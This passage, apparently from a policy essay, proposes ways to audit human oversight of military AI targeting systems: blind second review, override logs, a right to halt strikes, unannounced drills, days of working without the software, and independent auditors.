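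In Skitka's experiment, a second person in the cockpit made no clear difference. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether they work independently of the first. If two independent reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted errors, only about 4 errors should get past both. If the second mostly follows the first, close to 20 will. Auditors can count the errors that both miss. A large overlap would show that the second reviewer adds little, even if the two never spoke and missed the same errors because those were hard for everybody to spot.

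A second review is independent only if it is blind, meaning the reviewer sees neither the system's label nor the first reviewer's answer. This roughly doubles the time for each target. A force could reserve blind review for targets that are fixed, so the delay matters least to the attack, and close to civilians, who have the most to lose from a mistake.

### Overrides, halts and working by hand

An override log records each time a person rejects or changes a recommendation, and why. No experiment shows that keeping one improves decisions, but it would supply the counts of approvals and rejections that are missing from every public account of AI in war. If each entry takes ten seconds, logging 1,000 proposals a day would take less than three of the 240 hours worked by a team with ten reviewers on duty at all times.

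A rejection rate of zero is easy to misread, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that the staff approve everything. The planted errors would help to tell which. Logging can also discourage officers from rejecting recommendations. If only those who reject one have to write a reason, the log adds to the imbalance of blame that Amoroso and colleagues describe. Approvals should require a written reason too, which would double the typing for some staffs but still take little time.

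The right to halt has the strongest legal basis, because Article 57 already requires people to cancel an attack once the mistake becomes apparent. In practice, a junior analyst must be able to stop a strike without first persuading a colonel, and operators must be able to switch off a failing program. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises switched off detectors when accuracy fell. But people can badly misunderstand a control, as the Patriot crew did when it made its launchers ready without realising they would fire at once.

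Unannounced drills could test this. An auditor would have someone call a halt during an exercise and time how long everything takes to stop. Calling a halt delays the strike, so the auditor could also ask what happened afterwards to people who called halts that proved unnecessary.

Finally, staffs should practise working without the software, because an enemy can jam a network and a model can fail without warning. Less predictably, a model may be withdrawn, as when the Pentagon gave itself 180 days during the Anthropic dispute to remove one its analysts were using. Practice also maintains the skills people need to notice errors. Jack Shanahan's remark that targeting had withered as a career suggests those skills were scarce before Maven, though it doesn't show that practice would restore them.

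One working day a month without the system would take about 5% of a staff's time, and the staff would get less done on that day. Such days can also serve as a test, as the Air Force's DASH experiments already include runs without the tools as a comparison. If errors rise every time the software is off, the staff may have lost some skill, or the software may just be good. Comparing the same staff's unaided results from year to year would help to distinguish these explanations.

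All these audits need an auditor who doesn't work for the commander being audited. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would do much of the testing and would have to show that systems work against an enemy who adapts to them. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
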